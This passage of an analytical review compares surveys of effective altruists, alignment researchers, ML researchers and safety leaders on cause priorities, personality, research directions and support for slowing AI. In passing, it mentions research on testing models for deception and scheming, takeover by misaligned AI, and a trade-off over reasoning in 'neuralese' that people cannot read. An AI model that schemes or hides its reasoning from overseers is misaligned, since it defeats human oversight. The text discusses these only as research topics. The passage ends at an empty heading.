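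The surveys also measured engagement differently. Rethink Priorities asks people to rate themselves on a five-point scale, and describes the top level as helping to lead an EA group or working at an EA organisation. AE Studio measured hours of work, so someone who volunteers one evening a week could count the same as the head of a charity.

Berg tried to test Moss's claim in AE Studio's data by comparing newer and longer-standing members of the movement, and found no significant difference in their views on AI risk. But a person can belong to the movement for ten years and do little in it. With about 250 respondents, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

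One reader of Rethink Priorities' 2022 results argued that its measure of engagement relies too heavily on direct work. Someone who gives a large part of an ordinary salary to malaria charities may be just as committed as an AI safety researcher but count as less engaged. Another reader added that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had pushed people towards AI safety and that AI jobs made up a growing share of its job board. The link between engagement and prioritising AI may therefore partly reflect which jobs the movement offers.

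That argument weakens Moss's description of the movement, but it doesn't help AE Studio, whose rule also left out donors. AE Studio's *Survey for EAs*, the forum post that recruited respondents, offered the $40 donation only for people who met the five-hour rule. One reader, who gave away all income above a fixed cap and volunteered a few hours a month for an animal charity, was disappointed not to qualify. AE Studio replied that it still wanted such people's answers and would not exclude them.

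Berg nevertheless said later that the sample included only people who met the rule. AE Studio made 164 donations on behalf of about 250 EA respondents. Some of the other respondents probably replied after the donations stopped on 9 March 2024, but others may have been less involved than Berg believed. If so, Rethink Priorities' results suggest that they would give AI risk lower ratings.

The donations also suggest that animal advocates were over-represented. Respondents could choose which charity got their $40, and 81 of the 164 chose one that helps animals. Another 56 chose global health or mental health, 17 chose the Long-Term Future Fund and five chose biosecurity. Wild Animal Initiative alone received 31 donations, or 19%, whereas the 600 EAs whom Rethink Priorities had just surveyed would have given wild animal welfare about 5% of the movement's resources.

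Picking a charity for $40 is not the same as ranking causes, and none of the charities that respondents chose works only on AI safety. But a large bloc of animal advocates would also explain why almost twice as many of AE Studio's respondents gave animal welfare the top rating as gave it the next one down. That pattern had puzzled Moss, because ratings in the EA Survey cluster around the middle.

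The offer of a donation may have attracted particular groups. AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers* made the same offer, and one respondent heard about it on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt. The camp received 37 of that survey's 93 donations, although only seven of the 124 respondents said they were involved with it. Many others may have chosen it because they thought it needed the money.

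AE Studio sent EAs who did technical alignment work to its other questionnaire, so its EA sample also lacked many of the people most likely to rate AI risk highly.

Suppose a movement has 100 members, and 20 of them do technical alignment work. These 20 rate AI risk 5 out of 5 and global health 3.5. The other 80 give AI risk an average of 3.84, as AE Studio's sample did, and global health 4.2. In a survey of only the 80, AI risk would rank well behind global health. In a survey of all 100, the two would be about level, at 4.07 and 4.06, even with every member's ratings unchanged.

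Apart from the 3.84, these figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of EAs do technical alignment work. But the exclusion must have lowered the rating for AI risk somewhat. It also made EAs look worse at judging their own movement, because respondents were predicting the views of all EAs, including those AE Studio had sent elsewhere. The exclusion can't explain the whole error, though. For the average to reach the predicted 4.43, about half of all EAs would have to be alignment researchers who gave AI risk the maximum score.

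Moss's groups of highly involved EAs presumably included alignment researchers, which would have raised the groups' ratings of AI risk. Including them is right for measuring the views of the whole movement. AE Studio's sample is better suited to comparing alignment researchers with other EAs, but it doesn't represent the movement as a whole.

### The 2024 EA Survey

Rethink Priorities opened its next survey in December 2024 and published the results on causes a year later. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, summarises the answers of roughly 1,850 people. These are the shares who gave the highest ratings to five of the causes:

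| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | About 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | About 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | About 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

AI risks and global health had almost the same average rating, just below "near-top priority". Respondents could call more than one cause a top priority, so the 35% and the 30% overlap. Global health was the clear favourite in 2015, but ratings for AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since then, and they were the only causes whose ratings increased between 2022 and 2024. AE Studio may therefore have been right that EAs value animal welfare more than the 2020 survey implied, but not that they rate it above AI.

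Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how they would divide the movement's resources:

| Use of resources | All respondents | More engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | Not reported |

Including 10.0% for other causes, the averages for all respondents add up to about 106%, so they are only approximate. Engagement predicted people's answers far better than age, sex or ethnicity. But even the more engaged EAs would give over half of the movement's resources to people and animals alive now or in the near future. An alignment researcher who wanted AI risk to dominate the movement would be in a minority among them too.

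One reader of the results asked why AI risk should count as a longtermist cause, since many EAs expect the danger within ten years. People can worry about AI risk for their own children's sake, without a theory about distant generations. Rethink Priorities replied that people who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as much to longtermist causes as people who gave it low ratings. So concern about AI risk and support for longtermist causes usually go together, but an EA could want AI risk to come first and still tell AE Studio that longtermist causes should not be the main focus.

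EAs who prioritised AI risk were more likely to give the long-term future the most weight, to support projects with a small chance of a very large benefit, and to think that most of the future's value will lie in the experiences of digital minds. They were less likely to agree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, an idea that only 23% of all respondents had supported in 2022. Distrust of mainstream opinion might lead people to worry about AI, but people who already worry about AI might equally lose trust in experts who dismiss the danger.

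Nobody knows how well the EA Survey represents the movement, because there is no membership list to compare it with. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to reply. If so, EAs as a whole care more about global health, and less about AI, than the respondents do. About 40% fewer people took part than in 2022, so some of the apparent changes could be due to who stopped replying.

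In early 2025 Rethink Priorities planned a shorter survey for that year and a full one for 2026, but neither appears to have come out by December 2026. The figures on causes are therefore about two years old, and AI's rapid progress since then may have changed EAs' priorities.

### Age, sex and politics

AE Studio also gave both of its samples the same background and psychological questions, which allows a more direct comparison than the questions about causes. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, wrote up the alignment half. The main background differences were:

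| | EAs | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common age group | Over 30 | Under 30 |
| Share who are men | 60% | 84% |
| Men for each woman | About 2 | Almost 9 |
| Politically progressive | About 80% | About 55% |
| Number of conservatives | 2 | 4 |

These differences are large. The figures for EAs roughly match those from the 2024 EA Survey, which had a bigger sample. Its respondents had a median age of 31 and included 2.6 men for each woman. About 70% leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

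There is no comparable source for checking the figures for alignment researchers, and those figures cover only the technical side of the safety field. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, analysed the interests of 719 applicants who had stated their gender. Men were relatively more interested in interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), while women were relatively more interested in AI governance. The sample of alignment researchers would therefore probably have been less male if it had included policy researchers.

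The share of progressives was lower among alignment researchers, but only four of about 125 respondents called themselves conservative. Many of the rest wrote in their own political labels.

### Personality and moral values

AE Studio measured the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). EAs scored higher than alignment researchers on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

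AE Studio reported test statistics for these differences but not their size. Size can be measured with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. It is roughly t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where t is the test statistic and the n's are the sample sizes. For agreeableness that gives 3.07 × √(1/250 + 1/125), or about 0.34, and for conscientiousness about 0.30. *EA Survey Personality Traits in the EA Community*, Rethink Priorities' report on its own personality data, includes a discussion in which Moss cites 0.2 as a small effect and 0.4 as a medium one.

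With differences of this size, the two groups still overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen EA will be more agreeable than a randomly chosen alignment researcher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The differences in moral values seem larger. AE Studio's questionnaire measured compassion (care for the vulnerable and fairness), liberty (individual freedom, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth) and traditionalism (loyalty and respect for authority). Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but EAs scored higher on compassion than alignment researchers did. On liberty, both groups were spread around the middle, with EAs leaning slightly against it and alignment researchers slightly towards it. Liberty scores help predict whether an alignment researcher supports a pause in AI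 development.

The size of these gaps is harder to calculate. AE Studio used the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often each scores higher. With 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers, there are 31,250 pairs. The published count for liberty, 16,035, would mean that the alignment researcher scored higher in 51% of them, which is almost no difference. But AE Studio reports a p-value of about zero, meaning that chance would almost never produce a gap this big. The count and the p-value can both be correct only if the test included fewer people. If it included 200 EAs, the alignment researcher would score higher on liberty in about 64% of pairs, and the EA would score higher on compassion in about 67%. These rough estimates suggest moderate differences between groups that overlap heavily.

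Personality scores vary with age and sex, and AE Studio's published tests don't adjust for either, so some of these gaps may come from differences in the samples' ages and sex ratios.

### How far to trust the psychological results

AE Studio also compared both groups with the general population, and found them more neurotic, open, conscientious and extraverted. Rethink Priorities' data contradict part of this. The roughly 1,500 EAs who answered personality questions in its 2018 survey scored lower on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than AE Studio's sample. They averaged 3.74 for extraversion on a seven-point scale, slightly towards the introverted end. Rethink Priorities also found that male EAs were less neurotic than other men of the same age.

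Berg suggested that EAs might have changed in the intervening six years. Moss doubted it, since the group's age and sex makeup had barely changed. A more likely explanation for the gap in agreeableness is that Rethink Priorities asked people whether they were "critical, quarrelsome" and AE Studio had no such question. Many EAs described themselves as both warm and quarrelsome, so AE Studio's agreeableness scale may mostly have measured warmth. Moss also noted that people who spend more hours on effective altruism tend to describe themselves more favourably in both surveys. They may have more attractive personalities or care more about making a good impression.

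The comparison between EAs and alignment researchers is safer, because both groups answered the same questions in the same months. But AE Studio ran many comparisons without predicting the results in advance, and described the project as exploratory. It also published a tool that lets anyone run more. When a reader asked about cultural diversity, Berg reported a significant difference that nobody had set out to look for, between alignment researchers in urban areas and those elsewhere.

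Analysts usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. *Correlations Between Cause Prioritization and the Big Five*, an analysis of EA survey data, reports 55 tests, ten of which were significant. Chance alone would produce about two or three, so most of the ten are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

A simple correction is to divide the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. If AE Studio had compared only the five personality traits, the threshold would be 0.01, and the differences in agreeableness (p = 0.0023) and conscientiousness (p = 0.0058) would both be significant. With 55 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0009, and neither would be. The differences in compassion and liberty would be significant either way, if their p-values are as close to zero as AE Studio reports.

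No correction can make up for a sample of volunteers. If agreeableness made EAs more willing to spend fifteen minutes on a stranger's questionnaire but had no such effect on alignment researchers, the samples would differ in agreeableness even if the two communities didn't. A larger sample recruited the same way would only make that false result look more certain.

Even real differences in personality would explain little of why the two groups' priorities differ. Rethink Priorities found only small links between EAs' personalities and the causes they favoured. For example, EAs who were less inclined to imagine themselves in someone else's position were slightly more likely to support longtermist causes.

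## Do the groups think alignment research is on track, and what do they think is neglected?

Alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio in early 2024 generally doubted that their field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it was covering the plausible approaches. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying how models work internally, and least enthusiastic about theory. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, safety leaders mostly wanted extra resources to go to policy and advocacy, and few chose technical research. About 70% of ML researchers want society to give safety research a higher priority, but ML researchers don't generally think that working on alignment today is more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

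### How alignment researchers rate their own field

AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on whether current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". AE Studio now says on its website that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers believe today's methods will solve the problem in time. It gives no source, but the figure presumably comes from this survey. If so, the new wording changes the meaning, because a researcher could be sure that today's methods will fail and still think the field is on track, since current research might produce better ones.

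"Solve" is also a demanding standard. The same respondents were more hopeful that the field would make significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be.

To find out which kinds of research they favoured, AE Studio borrowed its categories from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an inventory of the field's projects. Respondents rated how promising each one was. Evaluations and interpretability came top, and the other three followed in this order:

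| Direction | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour |
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer |
| Controlling the model | Removing deception, editing or retraining models, and making their goals hold up in new situations |
| Making the AI solve it | Using AI systems to do alignment research or supervise stronger systems |
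| Theory | Designing systems with provable safety guarantees, or systems that accept correction (corrigibility) |

Respondents predicted this ranking accurately, so theory's low rank doesn't seem to come from researchers who privately value it but assume that nobody else does. EAs, by contrast, misjudged how their own movement ranked causes.

Respondents underestimated their colleagues' support for making alignment a more multidisciplinary field. They expected a lukewarm response, but more than 55% agreed with the idea. In written answers, they suggested disciplines including neuroscience, cognitive psychology, game theory, law and philosophy. One complained that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominate the field. Women were more likely than men to want a wider range of disciplines, but the sample included few women.

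### Do these results support neglected approaches?

Berg and colleagues concluded that the field should pursue more neglected approaches. They work for AE Studio, which does this kind of research and is looking for funders and collaborators. They disclosed this preference and released the anonymised data so that others could check the analysis. They used a language model to summarise the written answers because they had strong views on those questions.

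They argue that if the field is not on track and has left plausible approaches unexplored, someone should explore them. On its website, AE Studio adds that many approaches with a small chance of success can together have a good chance. For example, if 20 approaches each had a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. But this calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If all 20 required a reliable way to tell what a model is trying to do, and nobody found one, they would all fail.

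The ranking of research directions conflicts with AE Studio's own preferences, because Berg and colleagues say the neglected approaches it favours would probably all count as theory. They suspect researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. In their view, the field may be stuck at a "local optimum", where every small change looks worse even though a much better approach exists further away. A new line of research may also look unpromising just because few people have worked on it.

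The ranking could equally mean that researchers have considered theory and found it unpromising. They can consistently believe that the field has gaps and that theory is the wrong way to fill them. Their wish to involve more disciplines suggests one alternative. Someone could also doubt that the field is on track without thinking it needs new approaches. They might think that evaluations and interpretability are the right approaches but need ten times as many people, or more time before AGI arrives.

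*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety experts, offers some support for both interpretations. Interviewees often criticized the safety movement for relying too much on theoretical argument, which fits the low rating for theory. They also often criticized it for insularity and too little independent thought, which fits Berg and colleagues' suspicion that researchers follow fashion. But the criticism of theoretical argument may have been about how the movement argues for AI risk rather than about mathematical research on alignment. The interviewer also spoke to nobody from MIRI, which has a long history of theoretical work.

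AE Studio's data contain slight evidence against its explanation that impatience for results made theory unpopular. If that were right, impatient people would rate theory lower, but respondents who preferred smaller, earlier payments to larger, later ones rated it slightly higher. The correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and AE Studio tested many such relationships. Patience about money may also have little to do with patience about research.

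A bigger problem is that funders can't decide where to put the next grant just by knowing which research is "promising". Suppose 500 people work on interpretability and five on some branch of theory. A researcher might think interpretability is far more promising overall but still want the next person to work on theory, because a sixth theorist would add more than a 501st interpretability researcher. AE Studio didn't ask about the value of extra money or people. Its results are a good reason to look for gaps in the field, but they don't show that AE Studio's own projects would fill them.

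### A survey of 105 research areas

In a later survey, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did ask what extra money could achieve. *Expert Survey*, their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at nonprofits. The sample therefore mixes safety specialists with other ML researchers.

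Respondents chose the categories they knew best and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

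| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank | Ratings per measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 | 4 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | Joint 12 | 7–8 |
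| Formal verification: proving that a system meets a specification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 | 11 |
| Embedded agency: how an agent can reason about a world it is part of | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 | 11 |
| Finding the features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 | 6–7 |
| Training models on feedback from other AI systems | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 69 | 10 |
| Causal incentives: a formal account of what an agent has reason to do | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 | 10 |

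The broad pattern matches AE Studio's, with evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom. The exact ranks are much less reliable, because each area received only about five ratings on average. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, its score would have fallen to 18.4 and its rank to sixth.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking about $10 million and two years puts long-term research at a disadvantage. This could have produced the same bias towards quick results that Berg and colleagues suspect in the field. But the short deadline can't fully explain the low scores of the theoretical areas in the table, because only the tractability question mentioned money and time, and these areas also scored well below the leading evaluations on importance. The low threshold for severe harm may have contributed, since a theorist trying to prevent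 superintelligent AI from taking over is not mainly concerned with accidents that kill a hundred people.

Research on eliciting latent knowledge, which has a strong theoretical side, tries to get a model to report information it has learned even when it would not otherwise do so. It did score well on importance, averaging 4.25, but averaged only 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years.

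The experts also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. The most divisive area was building AI systems whose design makes them verifiable and robust, which AE Studio would count as theory. Its ratings had a variance of 2.8, while an equal split between 1s and 5s would give about 4, so some experts must think this work is very valuable and others must think it is nearly worthless. A funder willing to take risks might reasonably prefer an area like this to one that everybody considers mediocre.

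Respondents also disagreed sharply about whether it was worth looking for features and circuits, the patterns inside a model that represent concepts and carry out computations. They largely agreed that it was worth testing whether interpretability methods work and putting them to use. AE Studio treated interpretability as a single research direction, so its respondents' enthusiasm may not extend to every branch.

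Popular research can also be short of money. O'Brien and colleagues argue that evaluations of dangerous abilities get too little funding for their importance, even though AI companies, nonprofits and governments all work on them. Research on how multiple AI systems interact may also merit more support, since every area in that category ranked in the top 30. Both could be neglected relative to their value, even though neither is neglected in AE Studio's sense of falling outside the field's main agendas.

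Respondents proposed 16 areas beyond the 105 listed, which supports the view of AE Studio's respondents that existing categories leave gaps. The experts were optimistic about making some progress, with 52 of the 53 rating at least one area 4 or higher on both measures. This is consistent with AE Studio's results, because $10 million could bring measurable progress in one area without putting the whole field on track.

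### What safety leaders want more of

At the 2026 Summit, the organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems than they do now. The answer options ranged from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

Attendees most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59 whose answers the organisers published, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more, and the average answer was +0.78. The average was +0.51 for "better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future good as well as avoid disaster, and −0.14 for work on takeover by misaligned AI, the safety field's traditional concern.

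The last figure is too close to zero to show that attendees overall preferred less work. If their answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the standard error would be 0.13, nearly as large as the result. The average also combines two groups with different views. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

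The organisers also asked attendees to choose up to three of fourteen fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States led the list. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one.

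Attendees may have thought technical research was vital but already well supplied. One said that all the listed risks deserved much more support, so they had answered according to which were most neglected. In essays written for the meeting, attendees also broadly agreed that the field was held back by a shortage of talented people rather than a shortage of money. If technical groups can't find enough good people to hire, extra money may achieve more elsewhere, though policy groups may have the same problem.

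### The dispute over the Summit results

The objections to the Summit's selective invitations and pre-circulated essays matter most for these results. One critic called the Summit an echo chamber, saying the organisers polled like-minded people and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. Several widely read essays had argued for prioritising takeover by people using AI, which then ranked first.

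An organiser replied that the event's staff had recommended essays only at first, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Essays about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want were very popular, while some of the organisers' early choices got fewer votes. The organiser also said that disagreements about resources had partly prompted the survey, so many attendees would have thought about the question beforehand.

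The votes show that attendees liked these essays, but not whether they already agreed with them. The majority would disappear only if the essays had swayed at least 14 of the 43 people who wanted more work on takeover by people. That seems a lot if many had answered before reading the essays, which the organiser thought likely but did not have full data on. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a simple test of whether the essays swayed people.

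The choice of invitees is harder to correct for. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the invitations might have missed, including MIRI's, though an attendee thought two or three of the five were "decently" represented. MIRI's staff have been especially pessimistic about misaligned AI, so including more of them would probably have raised its score.

The first critic also found the question confusing. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another, while others may have wanted almost everything to grow. An answer of "less" could therefore mean either that the work is a waste or that it is good but something else needs the money more. So the results are better evidence of which problems these leaders consider underserved than of how they rank the dangers.

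### Have researchers become more hopeful since 2024?

AE Studio's results are nearly three years old, and parts of the field have since become more optimistic. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer researchers now expect to have only one chance to get alignment right. AI has improved through a series of models, so developers could find faults in one and correct them in the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that safeguards can evolve along with the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk, still fears that safeguards will not have enough time to evolve before AGI.

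Attendees at the Summit were divided in the same way in their essays. Some thought that alignment may be solvable and that researchers had largely dealt with worrying behaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought that current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

They also disagreed about handing alignment research over to AI, which AE Studio's respondents had ranked just above theory. Supporters thought it could work, while sceptics asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Nobody appears to have repeated AE Studio's question about whether the field is on track, so it is unclear how much typical researchers' views have changed.

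### Effective altruists

No known survey has asked a representative sample of EAs whether alignment research is on track or which approaches it neglects. AE Studio asked only alignment researchers those questions and asked EAs about cause areas instead.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, by the research group CaML, is a step towards a comparison. In 2026 CaML put a set of statements to 15 people it described as alignment researchers, then invited EA Forum readers to respond to the same statements. One was that work on understanding how language models learn is underrated compared with work on giving them specific behaviours. Another was that AI safety researchers neglect the suffering of animals and digital minds.

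CaML planned to compare the panel's answers with the readers', but the comparison would provide little evidence about typical alignment researchers or EAs, because the panel is small and includes the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, and the readers are volunteers. One reader declined to answer because the statements were too vague. Another thought the field neglects agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions, and wrote that "barely anyone is trying" to develop it. This reader considered reinforcement learning very dangerous and interpretability probably inadequate.

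### How mainstream ML researchers value safety research

ML researchers strongly support more safety research, at least when surveys define it broadly. In three waves of ESPAI, AI Impacts has asked them how much more or less society should prioritise it than at present. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in a 2019 survey, published in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

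| Year | Respondents | Want safety research prioritised more | Definition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | Work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, not at improving its abilities |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% | Work making AI more robust, trustworthy and faithful to its operator's intentions |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | As in 2016 |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | As in 2016 |

Support rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022, but the further rise in 2023 could easily be due to chance. So most of the growth came before the release of ChatGPT. It may already have happened by 2019, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their different definition could explain some of the apparent increase.

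Both definitions cover much more than preventing AI takeover. AI Impacts' examples included making models easier to interpret in order to improve safety, formal verification, policy research and work on existential risk. In 2023 it gave half the respondents an additional example about bias, which did not change the answers. An engineer who only wants more reliable self-driving cars could support "safety research" in this sense, so the 70% does not mean that most ML researchers back the safety field's agenda.

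Respondents also had to compare the ideal level of safety research with the present level. If funding for safety research doubled and support stayed at 70%, most researchers would want more even after the increase, provided they knew about it.

AI Impacts asked more specifically about alignment by summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI might follow people's instructions to the letter and still not give them what they want. Grace and colleagues report that 54% of respondents in 2023 considered this at least a very important problem, including 13% who put it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally did not consider it more valuable to work on today.

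These answers are consistent if researchers think the problem can wait. In the combined ESPAI forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and someone who expects it then may prefer to work on alignment once those systems are closer. A year's work on a very hard problem may also achieve little, even if the problem is important. The Summit's median respondent expected AGI by 2033, so safety leaders have much less reason to wait. The groups may therefore disagree about priorities partly because they disagree about dates. AI Impacts did not ask respondents for their reasons, and those who now expect human-level AI sooner might answer differently.

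ML researchers were also less concerned about alignment than the American public in Zhang and colleagues' survey. Respondents judged how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years. Researchers rated "value alignment", defined as making AI safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values, significantly lower than the public did, but still between "somewhat" and "very" important. They gave slightly more weight than the public to preventing failures in critical AI systems.

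ESPAI asked about one goal of alignment research, though not whether the research was on track. Respondents estimated the chance that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% put the chance at 40% or less, and about 20% put it at 60% or more. The median respondent saw a roughly even chance that, in 2043, at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

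## Do the groups want AI development slowed?

Most alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey in early 2024 supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown in AI development. ML researchers were divided. In the UCL survey that summer, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, which is a much weaker position. There are signs that support for a slowdown has grown since then. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development in July 2026. In November a press report described a survey in which most AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. But the letter doesn't show what share of employees agree with it, and the survey's methods are too unclear to compare it with older surveys.

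### Alignment researchers in 2024

More than 60% of respondents to AE Studio's survey agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". With about 125 respondents, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, the respondents were volunteers and may not have been representative of the whole field.

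They also generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrived, and a slowdown would give it more time. Most did not expect AGI within five years, so their support for slowing down did not depend on thinking AGI was imminent.

Katja Grace wrote in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about extinction had historically dismissed or ignored the option of slowing AI, although they commonly accepted that they should not actively speed it up. She caricatured the debate as one in which people suggested stopping dangerous AI only after spending a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and giving up. She based her account on impressions from conversations, not a survey. Opinion may have changed between 2022 and 2024, or many researchers may have favoured a slowdown all along without saying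 so.

Critics of AE Studio's question objected that it combines two questions. Someone who wants all frontier training to stop for ten years would agree with the statement, and so would someone who strongly opposes a pause but wants companies to take three times as long over each new model. Berg and colleagues headed the result "Alignment researchers support a pause", which is a stronger claim than the answers justify. Nearly everyone who wants a pause would presumably prefer a dramatic slowdown to no change, so the 60% is a reasonable estimate of support for slowing down dramatically or going further. Support for a pause itself could be much lower.

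The statement also leaves out conditions on which many people's answers would depend. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, conducted on an online forum, listed some of them as separate options, including pausing now in one country alone, pausing now only if the whole world does, and pausing if AI causes a major disaster or pushes unemployment above about 20%. Other options were heavy regulation to make progress very slow, restricting access to a few people as with nuclear technology, shutting AI down for decades, and never building AGI. A researcher who thinks a pause by one country would be useless but a global one is essential could not express that view in answering AE Studio's question.

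Support reportedly varied with experience, from about 55% among respondents who had published a paper to about 75% among those who had not. If overall support was 62%, around 44 of the 125 respondents had not published a paper, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. This suggests a real difference, but AE Studio's data allow so many comparisons that a few will show gaps this unlikely by chance.

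If the gap is real, it may be because alarm about AI draws newcomers into the field, or because people who have worked in it longer have grown calmer or taken jobs at companies that a pause would hurt. Unpublished researchers raised AE Studio's overall figure, but a small majority of the published ones also supported pausing or slowing AI development, which helps to answer the complaint that the respondents were too junior to represent the field.

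### What the liberty scores show

AE Studio also tested whether personality and moral values could predict researchers' positions on the survey's alignment questions. It used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The predictions were better than chance. For the statement on pausing or slowing AI, the most useful trait for predicting responses was how much a person valued liberty, including freedom from government control.

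Berg and colleagues thought this made sense, presumably because people who dislike government control would be wary of restrictions on research. However, a trait's importance in a random forest shows only how much it helped to separate supporters from everyone else, not whether people with that trait were more or less likely to support a pause. The score would be just as high if the people who valued liberty most were the strongest supporters, perhaps because they feared that a few companies would use AI to dominate everyone. A trait can also be the most useful predictor and still be a weak one, if the others are weaker.

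The question did not say whether companies would pause voluntarily or governments would force them to. This matters a great deal if concern for liberty affects the answers, because a libertarian researcher might welcome a voluntary agreement between companies but oppose a law with the same effect. Berg and colleagues suggested asking how researchers would react to a pause that governments enforced.

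### Safety work and capabilities work

Most of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed rejected the idea that research on AI's capabilities and research on its safety are mutually exclusive. People outside the field might expect supporters of a slowdown to believe they are, and the respondents expected their colleagues to believe it too. They similarly overestimated how stark their colleagues' views were on the timing of AGI.

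The norm against actively speeding up AI that Grace described may have contributed to the mistake. A researcher who often hears colleagues warn against advancing capabilities could easily conclude that they think any overlap between safety and capabilities work is harmful.

Berg and colleagues suggested that respondents held these views because they thought capabilities research was already moving so fast that alignment work was unlikely to speed it up much further. This is an interpretation, and AE Studio has an interest in the result, which bears on its own research plans. Respondents may have had a simpler reason, such as believing that methods for making a model follow instructions make it both safer and more useful.

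Either view is compatible with wanting a slowdown. If alignment needs ten more years of work and AGI is seven years away, the shortfall is three years. Suppose a new technique cuts the work needed to eight years but also improves models, so that AGI arrives after six and a half. The technique would be worth developing even though it sped up AI, because it would halve the shortfall to a year and a half. A two-year pause in building more powerful models would then close the gap, as long as alignment research continued. A researcher who accepted these figures would want both the technique and the pause.

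The trade-off is harder when a gain in capability makes a system less transparent. One reader of the forum poll suggested that someone working on capabilities at one of the safer companies might propose a design whose reasoning is harder to follow than the written steps of current models, but easier to follow than "neuralese", reasoning in a form that people cannot read. The design would make AI less safe if companies would otherwise have kept to written reasoning, but safer if they would otherwise have switched to neuralese. People who agree about the design itself could therefore disagree about whether building it helps, and a general question about whether safety and capabilities conflict would not capture that disagreement.

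### Mainstream ML researchers in 2023 and 2024

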